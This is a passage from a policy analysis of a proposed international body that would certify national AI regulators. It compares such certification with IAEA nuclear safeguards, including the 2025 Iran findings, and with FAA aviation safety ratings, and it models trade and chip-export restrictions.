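To stop governments from using the IAIO for political ends, Trager and colleagues want its board to include technical experts and civil society as well as states with and without frontier AI. They also think it important for an independent organisation to have permanent staff who do not answer to individual members. But they suggest the board could elect staff to limited terms, with regional quotas. An official who hoped for another term would have a reason not to offend the states that controlled the vote, so one long,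 non-renewable term would be safer.

### What the 2023 report leaves open

Under the proposal, the IAIO would certify states that "achieve and maintain full compliance" with its standards. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every state. For comparison, in 2024 the United States had the top grade on only nine of FATF's 40 Recommendations. The IAIO would have to decide which failures to tolerate and for how long, and Trager and colleagues do not explain how it would do so.

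The IAIO could issue provisional certificates to states that have just created a regulator and have no record for auditors to examine. These would let a state trade for a year or two while its regulator builds a record. They should cover only ordinary AI products, because a state could import enough advanced chips in that time to have little need of a full certificate. They should also lapse automatically, because they could otherwise drag on, like Haiti's five years on the grey list.

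Graded findings would distinguish a regulator with late paperwork from one that cannot stop a dangerous release. The grey list is too coarse to do this, since it includes both Kuwait, which has three items left on its plan, and Lebanon, which has ten. The IAIO could publish minor findings without penalty, set deadlines for fixing serious ones, and reserve immediate withdrawal for cases like ICAO's Significant Safety Concerns. More grades would help the board treat regulators fairly, but would also make it easier to favor an ally with a milder grade.

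FATF's deadlines would be too slow for AI. Kuwait was listed 20 months after its evaluation, and in that time leading models could become four times larger at the pace Trager and colleagues cited in 2023. A regulator can write a procedure in weeks but may need a year to recruit specialists, so each problem needs its own deadline. If a state needs more time, the IAIO should announce the extension and the reason.

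An appeal could go to a panel of experts who took no part in the audit. They could check whether the auditors got the facts right and applied the standard the same way they had to other states, and leave the choice of penalty to the board. The finding should normally stay in force during the appeal, since a state could otherwise keep trading for years by appealing. But a state might then lose contracts because of a mistaken finding, so the panel would have to work quickly, perhaps within two or three months.

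Withdrawing a certificate is harder than refusing one, because companies will already have signed contracts and built data centres that depend on it. After the Privacy Shield ruling, European companies could at least look for another legal way to send data. A country that lost its AI certificate might have no alternative, and its best developers would suffer for their regulator's failure. A notice period would reduce the harm, but it would also give the government time to stockpile chips. The IAIO could suspend access to new chips immediately and give existing customers of the country's AI products several months to find other suppliers.

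## How a finding against a regulator differs from an IAEA finding

If the IAIO refused a state a certificate, it would be judging that the government supervises its companies badly. An IAEA finding is about nuclear material. The IAEA concludes either that a state has broken its agreement with the agency or that it cannot tell whether material has gone into weapons. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" sometimes have the IAIO's kind of judgment in mind and sometimes the IAEA's.

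### Counting uranium and plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. Each state's agreement with the agency sets out the details and is based on a standard text, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in April 1971, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. The state declares its nuclear material, and the agreement covers all such material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control, whoever owns it.

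The IAEA's standard text makes bookkeeping the main method. Each plant is divided into areas, and for each area the inspectors work out how much material is missing over a given period:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg of enriched uranium, receives 250 kg, ships 300 kg and ends the year with 349 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. If the plant's measurements are accurate only to within 2 kg, the difference may be measurement error. The IAEA's technical conclusion therefore has to give the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

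The agency judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Bookkeeping alone works badly at very large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and random samples.

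AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. The computation thresholds in AI laws are only rough guides to danger, and they go out of date as algorithms improve, whereas that much plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today.

The IAEA depends on national authorities. Each state must run its own system for recording and controlling nuclear material, and the agency verifies that system's findings, taking account of how effective the system is and avoiding duplication of the state's work where it should. But the agency must also make its own measurements, so it can catch a national authority that reports false figures. The IAIO would mostly lack this check on what regulators told it.

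### What the Board has to establish

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of 35 governments. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this sequence as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses the word "shall" at each step. In practice, the governments on the Board vote, and they can delay. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the last three steps can happen together or one after another.

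Paragraph 19 of the standard agreement also lets the Board report a state if the agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone into weapons. Before doing so, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more.

Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators of paragraph 19 wanted a realistic standard of proof, since inspectors were unlikely to find an actual bomb. For the same reason, the agreement tells the agency to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". But Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, does not think that not knowing what happened to nuclear material is enough for the Board to conclude that a state has diverted it. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any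 reasonable explanation. A state that refuses to cooperate at all, however, has already breached its agreement, and the Board can find non-compliance without establishing where the material went.

Some lawyers read the agency's powers more narrowly. In 2012 Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* argued that the agency could lawfully judge only whether Iran had diverted its declared material. By that test, Iran was in full compliance. Carlson answers that the agreement covers all material a state is required to put under safeguards, including material it hid. His reading is more convincing, because otherwise a state could escape the rules by not declaring its uranium.

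The IAEA has never agreed on definitions of "diversion" or "non-compliance". Carlson counts only six findings of non-compliance up to 2022, against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. An AI certifier would need to make decisions much more often, so it would have more precedents to follow but less time for each case.

### Iran in 2025

IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places in Iran that the government had never declared as nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its Board in June 2025 that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He also said Iran had tried to clean up the locations. The Board had adopted five resolutions since 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate.

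Grossi's report of 31 May 2025 concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that Grossi found no credible signs of such a programme continuing. The association thought Iran had clearly broken its obligations, but warned that censuring it during its talks with the United States could damage the diplomacy.

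The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, three voted against and eleven abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

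Iran called the decision political. In a joint statement quoted by Iran International, its foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation said that none of the agency's reports had mentioned non-compliance or diversion. In its written reply to the May report, Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination and correctly said that the NPT does not ban enriching uranium to 60 per cent, but the Board had based its finding on Iran's failure to explain the particles. Iran's complaint about the reports is stronger, because under the Statute the inspectors are supposed to report non-compliance first. However, under paragraph 19 the Board can reach its own conclusion from the facts the director general gives it.

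Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the agency lost track of material it had previously measured. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is 10.6 times the significant quantity of 25 kg.

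The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a Board resolution of June, noted that the agency could draw no conclusion about this material for 2025. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, nearly 15 months after its finding. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the war made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Carlson wrote before the war that a state may limit access temporarily for reasons such as a major safety problem, but must promptly make other arrangements with the agency. Iran's argument would therefore be stronger if it had offered other arrangements.

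The referral may achieve little. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China voted against the referral. Action by the council is unlikely because both can veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### The two findings compared

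| | IAEA finding | Finding against an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Nuclear material and the state's cooperation with inspectors | AI laws, the regulator and its enforcement |
| Evidence | Measurements, samples, records and site visits | Laws, case files, interviews and staff tests |
| Form | Compliance or non-compliance | Scores or grades, which the certifier turns into a yes or no |
| Whose conduct | The state's own, including its failure to declare what its firms hold | The state's failure to control its firms |
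| Intent | Not required | Not required |
| Who decides | The Board, usually by a simple majority | Not settled |
| Consequence | A report to the Security Council and possible loss of the agency's help | Loss of trade with member states |
| Remedy | Explanations, declarations and access | New laws, staff or enforcement |
| Typical error | Missing a secret site | Passing a regulator that misses a dangerous project |

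Neither the IAEA nor a certifier has to show intent, but a certifier would probably give intent more weight when choosing a remedy. A regulator might miss a dangerous training run because it has only three technical staff, or because a minister told it not to look. Staff training would help in the first case but not in the second, where it might even teach officials how to make their files look better.

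The IAEA's finding is less absolute than the table suggests, because the agency also draws annual conclusions about states. For states that have accepted its wider inspection powers under the 1997 Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For most others, it can conclude this only about declared material. An AI certificate could make the same distinction by stating whether anyone had independently checked the regulator's information.

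To clear the IAEA's finding, Iran has to account for its past activities. The IAEA Board wants to know where the uranium particles came from and where the missing material and equipment are now, and Iran may have destroyed some of the evidence. A failed AI regulator would usually need to show only that it would do better in future. It could hire inspectors and start checking data centres without explaining why it hadn't checked them before. This makes an AI finding easier to lift, but the certifier might lift it without learning whether a developer had trained a dangerous model while the regulator was failing.

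The decisions also differ in how easily states can challenge them. Disputes about a standard safeguards agreement can go to three arbitrators, except disputes about a paragraph 19 finding. A board would have more trouble justifying this exception if its finding ended a state's trade in AI.

### When is a state responsible for a company?

States are not usually responsible under international law for everything private companies do. A company's act counts as the state's if the state directed or controlled it. Otherwise the state is responsible only for its own failures, such as not taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm abroad.

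The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea, explained this duty in a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. A company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. The chamber said the sponsoring state must adopt laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate for making the company comply. A state that has done this does not have to pay for damage the company still causes. The chamber also rejected a lower standard for developing countries, because companies might then seek out "sponsoring States of convenience".

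AI certification would apply much the same idea before any damage happened. The IAIO would assess whether a state had taken reasonable steps to control its developers, and the state would not automatically lose its certificate because of a developer's misconduct. A state could also fail if its regulator would have been unable to stop misconduct, even if no developer had done anything wrong.

Safeguards agreements are stricter, because a state has failed to declare uranium even if a private laboratory kept it without the government's knowledge. The consequences depend partly on why the state failed to declare it. Carlson describes two cases, South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008, in which a state failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The IAEA's Board treated both breaches as very serious but did not find non-compliance. Both countries had problems such as poor training,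 a regulator without enough independence, and a weak culture of following the rules.

In 2004, South Korea's government said that scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without its knowledge. A state that has failed to declare material has to satisfy the IAEA that the failure had nothing to do with weapons, and a weak regulator can support an innocent explanation. Under certification by an organisation like the IAIO, the regulator's weakness would itself be the violation, so South Korea would have been admitting to one by offering the same defence.

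Each approach suits its purpose. The IAEA tries to determine whether a government is secretly seeking weapons, and incompetence suggests that it may not be. With AI, a company could cause a disaster that its government never wanted, so a regulator that doesn't know what companies are doing is dangerous even if everyone in it is honest.

### One hidden training run, three explanations

Suppose a company in a certified state has a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips. It says it rents them to many small customers, but it is actually using them to train a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take about 145 days.

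An international facility inspector modelled on the IAEA could visit declared data centres and check what the chips are doing, while an international certifier could examine only the national regulator.

In the simplest version, the regulator catches the company. On day 50 its staff notice that none of the company's recorded customers is large enough to explain how busy the chips are. They stop the run when it is about a third complete, fine the company and report the case. The facility inspector would record an undeclared run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would probably accept the state's explanation, since the government found the problem itself. The certifier would have good evidence that the regulator works, though it might ask why the discovery took 50 days. If it only counted violations, it would give the regulator a lower rating because of this case.

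Now suppose a technician at the data centre reports the suspicious activity, but the official in charge at the regulator knows that his minister wants the company to succeed and does nothing. The company finishes the model. A facility inspector who visited during the run could find the same mismatch between the customer records and the chips. If the state had no credible explanation and refused to let inspectors see more, the inspector could make a finding on that basis, without proving that the official had ignored a warning.

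The certifier's finding would depend on the regulator's records. If the technician's report was in the files and the auditors happened to choose it, they would see that nobody had replied. That would be a serious finding, because the regulator had the information and did not use it. If the official had taken the report by telephone and written nothing down, the files would show an uneventful year. The auditors might suspect something if they also knew how many chips the company had, but they could not enter the data centre to check.

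In the last version, the training run is a secret military project. The defence ministry has hired the company to train the model and told it to say nothing. The regulator has no authority over military projects and does not know about this one, so the certifier would have no reason to fault the regulator, and the state could keep its certificate with excellent marks. The certificate would be correct under the rules, because Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI.

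The facility inspector would probably notice something, because the company had declared the data centre as an ordinary commercial one. Whether that counted as a violation would depend on the treaty. If the treaty let governments withdraw data centres for military use and this government had given notice, the inspector would have to leave. Without notice, the inspector could treat a refusal of access as a breach, much as the IAEA does, though it still could not tell anyone what the model was for.

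These examples assume that the inspector can identify a training run, which would be much harder than detecting uranium. The particles in Iran remained for many years after the activities that produced them, despite an attempt to remove them. A company can delete its computing logs and copy the finished model to another country. Inspectors who arrived a month after the run ended might find 20,000 chips doing legitimate work for small customers. A facility inspector would therefore need to monitor data centres almost continuously and have reliable records of where the chips were.

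### Military projects

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as powering a submarine. The state must inform the agency, promise not to use the material for weapons, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets, and safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have begun discussing such arrangements with the agency.

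This exception is narrower than the one in the AI proposal because states without nuclear weapons have already agreed not to make them, while governments have made no comparable promise about military AI. If a state moved a frontier AI project from a company to its army, it would not break any rule or have to tell anyone.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and does not require them to accept safeguards. According to the IAEA's glossary, they have offered some or all of their civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency selects which to inspect. They did so partly to show other countries that accepting inspections would not put those countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. An AI inspectorate that closely copied the IAEA would therefore have its weakest powers in the two countries that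 build most frontier models.

The IAIO could at least copy the notice requirement. A certified state would have to report when it transferred a large data centre or a licensed project to military use, and how many chips were involved, but not what they were for. Other governments would then know that the certificate no longer covered that computing power. They could also see whether a state was moving so much out of the civilian sector that certifying the rest meant little. Secret military projects that had never been civilian would remain outside the system.

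### The IAEA also reviews regulators

Besides inspecting nuclear material, the IAEA helps governments judge their nuclear safety regulators. Its Statute lets it apply its safety standards to a state's own nuclear activities only if the state asks. Since 2006 it has run the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which sends teams of senior regulators from other countries to examine a national regulator. They compare the country's laws and the regulator's independence, staffing, licensing and inspections with the IAEA's safety standards. They make recommendations where the regulator falls short, suggest smaller improvements and praise good practices. A follow-up team usually visits a few years later to see what has changed.

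The IAEA's peer reviews of national nuclear regulators cover almost everything an AI certifier would examine, but they have no pass mark. A bad review does not lead to a Security Council referral or restrictions on the country's nuclear trade. EU law requires member states to invite an international review at least every ten years, but the recommendations are still only advice.

Japan shows the limits of this approach. A review team that visited in 2007 praised the country's comprehensive legal framework and advised it to clarify the roles of its two main nuclear safety bodies. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and Japan replaced the regulator in 2012. A certifier that required regulators to be independent might have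 failed Japan in 2007, although its reviewers might also have been too polite to do so. It would also have needed to explain why a country with such a good reputation should lose trade.

The IAEA assigns safety reviews and safeguards to different departments, so a state that invites a review can admit that its inspectors are badly trained without worrying that the admission will be used as evidence that it is hiding a weapons programme. The separation also helps the agency avoid treating a good regulator as proof that a government is honest, since a country could run its power stations well and build a bomb elsewhere.

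The IAIO would judge the quality of a regulator and attach a trade penalty to the result, two functions the IAEA keeps separate. FATF's grey list does something similar in finance, so the combination is possible. But the IAEA's experience suggests two precautions. The people who advise a struggling regulator should not decide on its certificate, and the certificate should state plainly that it is no guarantee against secret projects, because buyers of AI products might otherwise treat it as one.

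### Could one system do both?

Certification has an advantage in speed. The IAEA's Board took five years to go from its first resolution on Iran's undeclared sites to its finding against the country, and it depended on Iran's cooperation throughout. The IAIO could let a certificate expire if a state did not provide evidence in time, without having to prove that a company had built anything dangerous. The firewall would keep foreign inspectors out of companies' laboratories.

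Certification may still feel intrusive to governments, and some might prefer to let foreign inspectors count their AI chips. An IAEA safeguards inspector measures uranium and checks records, and the agency may request only the information it needs. A certifier would ask why a minister overruled an official, or whether the regulator has enough money.

Certification can pass a state that has a dangerous project. This is a serious objection, though facility inspections can miss such projects too. Until 1991, Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while the IAEA inspected its declared nuclear sites, and some of the secret work took place at a research centre that inspectors were visiting. The agency then gained wider powers. An AI certifier would start from a weaker position because it would not normally visit data centres.

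A combined system could follow paragraph 7 of the standard safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA uses the state's figures and tests them with its own measurements. The IAIO would audit the regulator and also check a few licensed data centres chosen at random. It would check only facts that reveal few technical secrets, such as the number of chips and how much computation they had done. If the regulator reported that a company had used 10²⁵ FLOP and the data centre's records showed ten times as much, the IAIO would know that the regulator had missed the extra computation or kept quiet about it. These checks would have caught the hidden training run that the regulator ignored, but only if the inspectors had chosen that data centre.

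Even limited visits would worry companies, but there are precedents for managing this. The standard safeguards agreement lets inspectors examine sensitive designs at the state's premises without taking the documents away. A state can also object to a particular inspector, though the IAEA's Board may step in if the state keeps refusing. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its new uranium centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA eventually agreed on a way to inspect the plant without seeing everything. Argentina and Brazil, which once suspected each other of seeking nuclear weapons, have a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA and uses inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. The United States and China might accept inspections by each other more readily than inspections by an organisation in which dozens of governments could learn their secrets, although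 they would first have to trust each other not to steal them.

The two kinds of finding should have different consequences. If an audit found that a regulator was weak, the state would get a deadline and help to improve it. If a site visit contradicted what the state had told the IAIO, the state would have to explain the difference quickly, and refusing would count against it, as it does under IAEA safeguards. The IAIO could then suspend the certificate without deciding whether the state was incompetent or dishonest. It should still accept a good explanation, because even an honest regulator will sometimes receive false figures from a company.

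The IAIO could start with certification and add site visits once the technology for checking computation is ready. States might agree to visits to small data centres first, because these are less likely to contain valuable secrets. But visits would be most useful at the largest centres, whose owners and governments have the most to lose from being inspected.

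## Trade restrictions on uncertified jurisdictions

A state that failed an audit by the International AI Organization (IAIO) would lose nothing until other governments acted. Trager and colleagues want members to refuse AI products from uncertified states, and to refuse to sell those states the chips, models and other inputs that AI developers need.

### Refusing imports, refusing exports

Members would allow the import or sale of an AI product only if every jurisdiction that contributed AI to it had a certificate. If a company in a certified country made phones with a voice assistant that a supplier had trained in an uncertified country, no member would allow the company to sell those phones. The company would probably change suppliers long before customs officials got involved, so companies that had done nothing wrong would do much of the enforcement.

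This restriction puts pressure on states that sell AI abroad. A state that sells none could ignore it, and one with a very large home market could partly ignore it. It also would not prevent developers in an uncertified state from training a dangerous model that someone might steal or misuse.

Export controls deal with that danger more directly, because a developer can't train a frontier model without advanced chips. Governments already coordinate export controls through four arrangements, which cover missile technology, nuclear supplies, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. Members tell each other which exports could be sensitive and how they decide on them, and they follow a "no undercut" policy so that a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another. These arrangements are a reasonable model for chips because some of the goods they control, such as ordinary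 chemicals and laboratory equipment, also have many peaceful uses.

A few countries could enforce the chip restriction on their own, because American companies design most of the advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and the most advanced production machines come from the Netherlands. An import restriction needs many more members, because customers for AI are everywhere. Chips that a country already has would keep working under a chip restriction, so a state that lost its certificate with 50,000 of them in its data centres could go on training models for years.

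The United States nearly adopted a country-by-country system for restricting chip exports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most of the world fell in between, with a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A government could raise its limit by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with America's. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the tiers would damage relations with dozens of countries.

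A country's tier depended mainly on its relationship with the United States. Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one, although the EU's AI Act applies in both countries.

American controls on sales to China predate the tiers and did not depend on them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, and the US government has sometimes changed the restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. An IAIO certificate would add a criterion that any country could try to meet.

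### How the United States turns a finding into a restriction

The United States has assessed foreign aviation regulators and restricted the airlines they oversee for more than thirty years. According to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order, the agency began examining whether other countries' aviation authorities followed ICAO's standards after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. Its assessors use ICAO's eight critical elements to judge a country's oversight, regardless of individual airlines' records, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

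The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. A Category 1 rating allows the country's airlines to seek new routes to the United States or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA first assesses a country only when one of its airlines applies to do business in the United States. It visited Kazakhstan in September 2026 while Air Astana was seeking permission to fly to the United States, according to Qazinform's *FAA completes five-day aviation safety assessment in Kazakhstan* (2026). Similarly, a country that wanted to start exporting AI would need an IAIO certificate.

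The Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, describes how the FAA rates foreign aviation authorities. At least once a year the FAA ranks Category 1 countries by risk, using ICAO's findings, inspections of foreign aircraft, complaints and other information. It may raise its concerns informally first. If the foreign authority does not deal with them, the FAA gives formal notice of a reassessment and immediately freezes the country's flights and joint ticketing at their current levels. Assessors then examine the authority and list their findings, and the authority can show that it has fixed them. Officials from both countries review each finding and sign a record of which are still open. The FAA then decides the rating. A country that drops to Category 2 receives a plan for correcting its problems and can ask for another assessment when it is ready.

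Since 2022, the FAA has partly penalized countries before reaching a verdict on their safety oversight, by freezing their airlines' expansion in the US market. It added the freeze partly to resist outside pressure for delay, because governments gain little by stalling while it is in place. An AI certifier could similarly bar new chip sales to a country as soon as it opened a serious case, though a country that turned out to be innocent would have a legitimate grievance.

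### Mexico's 28 months in Category 2

Mexico lost its rating under an earlier version of this procedure, without the automatic freeze. The FAA reassessed the Mexican aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found about two dozen problems, of which Mexico had resolved only four (Shepardson, Rucinski and Torres 2021, *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*). On 20 May 2021 Mexico's Congress published changes to its aviation law. *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit* (Landa Thierry and González 2021) connects the reform to the FAA's findings. Two days later Mexican officials telephoned the FAA to argue against a downgrade, and on 24 May President Andrés Manuel López Obrador publicly asked that the rating not be lowered.

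The FAA announced the downgrade on 25 May in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights. The FAA also promised closer scrutiny of Mexican flights and offered experts to help the authority recover.

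Mexico's deputy transport minister, Carlos Morán, hoped to recover the Category 1 rating in less than three months. A downgrade in 2010 had lasted about four months, but this one lasted almost 28. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* reports that Mexico apparently failed a technical review during that time, by which point the FAA had carried out seven reviews. In April 2023 Mexico's Congress reorganised the aviation authority, which Air Freight News describes as one of the requirements for recovery. The FAA sent teams of experts several times and restored the rating on 14 September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

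The freeze hurt Mexican airlines because traffic was growing quickly as the pandemic eased. Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered aircraft to the United States, and Volaris had to shelve several new routes, Skift (2023) reported. American airlines faced no such limit. A member of Mexico's Congress complained in April 2023 that they had announced 35 new routes while Mexico could open none, according to a press summary from the Cámara de Diputados (2023). Mexican airlines' share of traffic between the two countries fell from 32 per cent before the downgrade to about 27 per cent in early 2023, by Argus' calculation in *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the airlines' loss at more than a billion dollars, though she had an incentive to give a high figure.

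The downgrade of Mexico's aviation regulator hurt careful airlines as well as careless ones. Delta, Aeromexico's American partner, pointed out that the downgrade was not about Aeromexico. Airlines in that position have a strong reason to lobby their government for a better regulator, and AI developers would too.

The FAA is reassessing Mexico. It checked 339 items in 2026 and made 21 observations, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026), so Mexico did well on about 94 per cent of the items. But Mexico had roughly as many problems in 2021, when it lost its rating, so the result will depend on how serious the new ones are and whether Mexico fixes them. The FAA scheduled a follow-up visit for December and plans to announce its decision in February 2027.

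### The same standard, two judges

The FAA applies ICAO's standards but assesses compliance independently. ICAO raised two Significant Safety Concerns about India in December 2012 and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA audited India the following month and downgraded it in January 2014, according to PTI's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The main reason was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in 2015. Thailand was still in Category 2 in May 2021, more than three years after ICAO lifted its safety concern about the country.

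These differences show that a state can satisfy ICAO and still lose market access. Both bodies may have been right, since ICAO was deciding whether an immediate danger had passed and the FAA was judging the whole system.

When governments assess foreign regulators themselves, their motives also come under suspicion. An aviation consultant told Shepardson and colleagues that American carriers would "win big" from Mexico's downgrade, and Courthouse News' *FAA restores Mexico's top air safety rating* reports that some people questioned the FAA's motives and the time it took. The FAA found two dozen problems, so protectionism is unlikely to be the main explanation. Still, a government will face accusations of protectionism if its own companies stand to gain from its judgment. Under certification, the IAIO would make the finding and governments would apply it.

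### A restriction in every member's law

The United States can choose whether to restrict a country's airlines. The basic version of the IAIO proposal would give members a similar choice about trade restrictions, but the strong version would certify only jurisdictions that have these restrictions in domestic law.

Suppose a certification scheme has 20 members, and a state loses its certificate. Each member that refuses to import the state's AI loses 2 units, because the alternatives are more expensive or worse. Each refusal also adds pressure on the state, which is worth 3 units to the members as a group, or 0.15 to each. If all 20 refuse, they lose 40 units and gain 60, so the group should act. But a single government loses 2 units by refusing and gets back only 0.15, so it would rather leave enforcement to the others. If every government reasons this way, none of them will enforce the restrictions.

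Under the strong version, a member that dropped its restriction would lose its own certificate and with it access to the other 19 markets. If sales to those markets are worth 9, the government would save 2 by not enforcing the restriction but lose 9. It could avoid this loss only by persuading the other members to change the rules. Trager and colleagues note that requiring enforcement in domestic law has worked well in some areas of shipping, and that politicians could present the tougher agreement to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem.

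The law could refer to the IAIO's current list of certified states, so officials would know which products to stop without waiting for a minister's decision. Some parliaments would dislike giving a foreign organisation's list automatic legal effect. A minister might also grant generous exemptions, or customs officers might never check. The IAIO's auditors would therefore also have to examine trade enforcement, including how many exemptions the government had granted and to whom.

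Automatic enforcement solves the problem of reluctant governments, but some governments would be too eager. A member whose own companies compete with the banned products might welcome the ban and be slow to lift it. The agreement should therefore oblige members to lift restrictions as promptly as they impose them. Members would also need some freedom to act in an emergency. Britain acted bilaterally in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh, after an airliner from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai desert. Whether trade law allows such restrictions is a separate question.

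### When joining pays

A state's decision to join would depend on how much of its foreign market the members made up. Suppose a state earns 20 units a year from selling AI abroad and would have to spend 8 a year to meet the IAIO's standard. Staying out would cost it 6 a year if members made up 30 per cent of its foreign market and 10 if they made up half, so it would join only in the second case.

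Break-even share = cost of compliance ÷ foreign AI sales = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

This calculation assumes that members block all of the state's sales, that the state can't find other customers, and that other states don't react. It also leaves out any benefit from safer AI at home. Changing these assumptions can shift the break-even share a great deal.

| Case | Effect on the state | Joining pays when members exceed |
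|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Compliance costs 8 | 40% of its market |
| Good regulation is worth 4 to its own people | The net cost of compliance falls to 4 | 20% |
| A powerful outsider retaliates against states that join | Joining costs 3 more | 55% |
| Half of the sales escape the ban | Staying out costs half as much | 80% |
| Members may not sell AI to outsiders | Joining loses the rest of its market | 70% |
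| Members also cut off chips worth 6 a year | Staying out costs 6 more | 10% |

Trager and colleagues suggest withholding AI models and products, as well as chips, from uncertified states. For a state that sells AI but makes no chips, a ban on selling products to outsiders is mostly a burden. If members make up 60 per cent of its market, joining would leave it with 4 (12 in sales minus 8 in costs), while staying out would leave it with 8. A regime that restricted only chips and the most dangerous models would give less protection but would be much easier to start.

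A rival bloc could keep the state out of the IAIO even when IAIO members make up more of the market. Suppose they make up 45 per cent, the bloc 35 per cent and uncommitted states 20 per cent. The bloc buys AI only from its own members, and its looser standard costs 3 to meet. If the state joins the IAIO, it sells 13 units' worth and pays 8, keeping 5. If it joins the bloc, it sells 11 and pays 3, keeping 8. With these costs, the IAIO's market share would have to exceed the bloc's by more than 25 percentage points for joining it to be the better choice. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has no such trade rule, but its members could create one if they saw certification as a Western device to shut them out.

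The threat of a trade ban may be weaker against a dominant exporter. Suppose a country earns 100 units from selling AI abroad, 40 of them from members. A ban would cost it 40, far more than a regulator would cost. But if the members' hospitals, banks and software companies had no good substitute for its products, the ban might cost members 60. The exporter would then know that a ban would hurt members more than itself. The United States is probably closest to this position. A certifier could put real pressure on a medium-sized state with a small AI industry, but it might have to rely on persuasion with the largest exporter.

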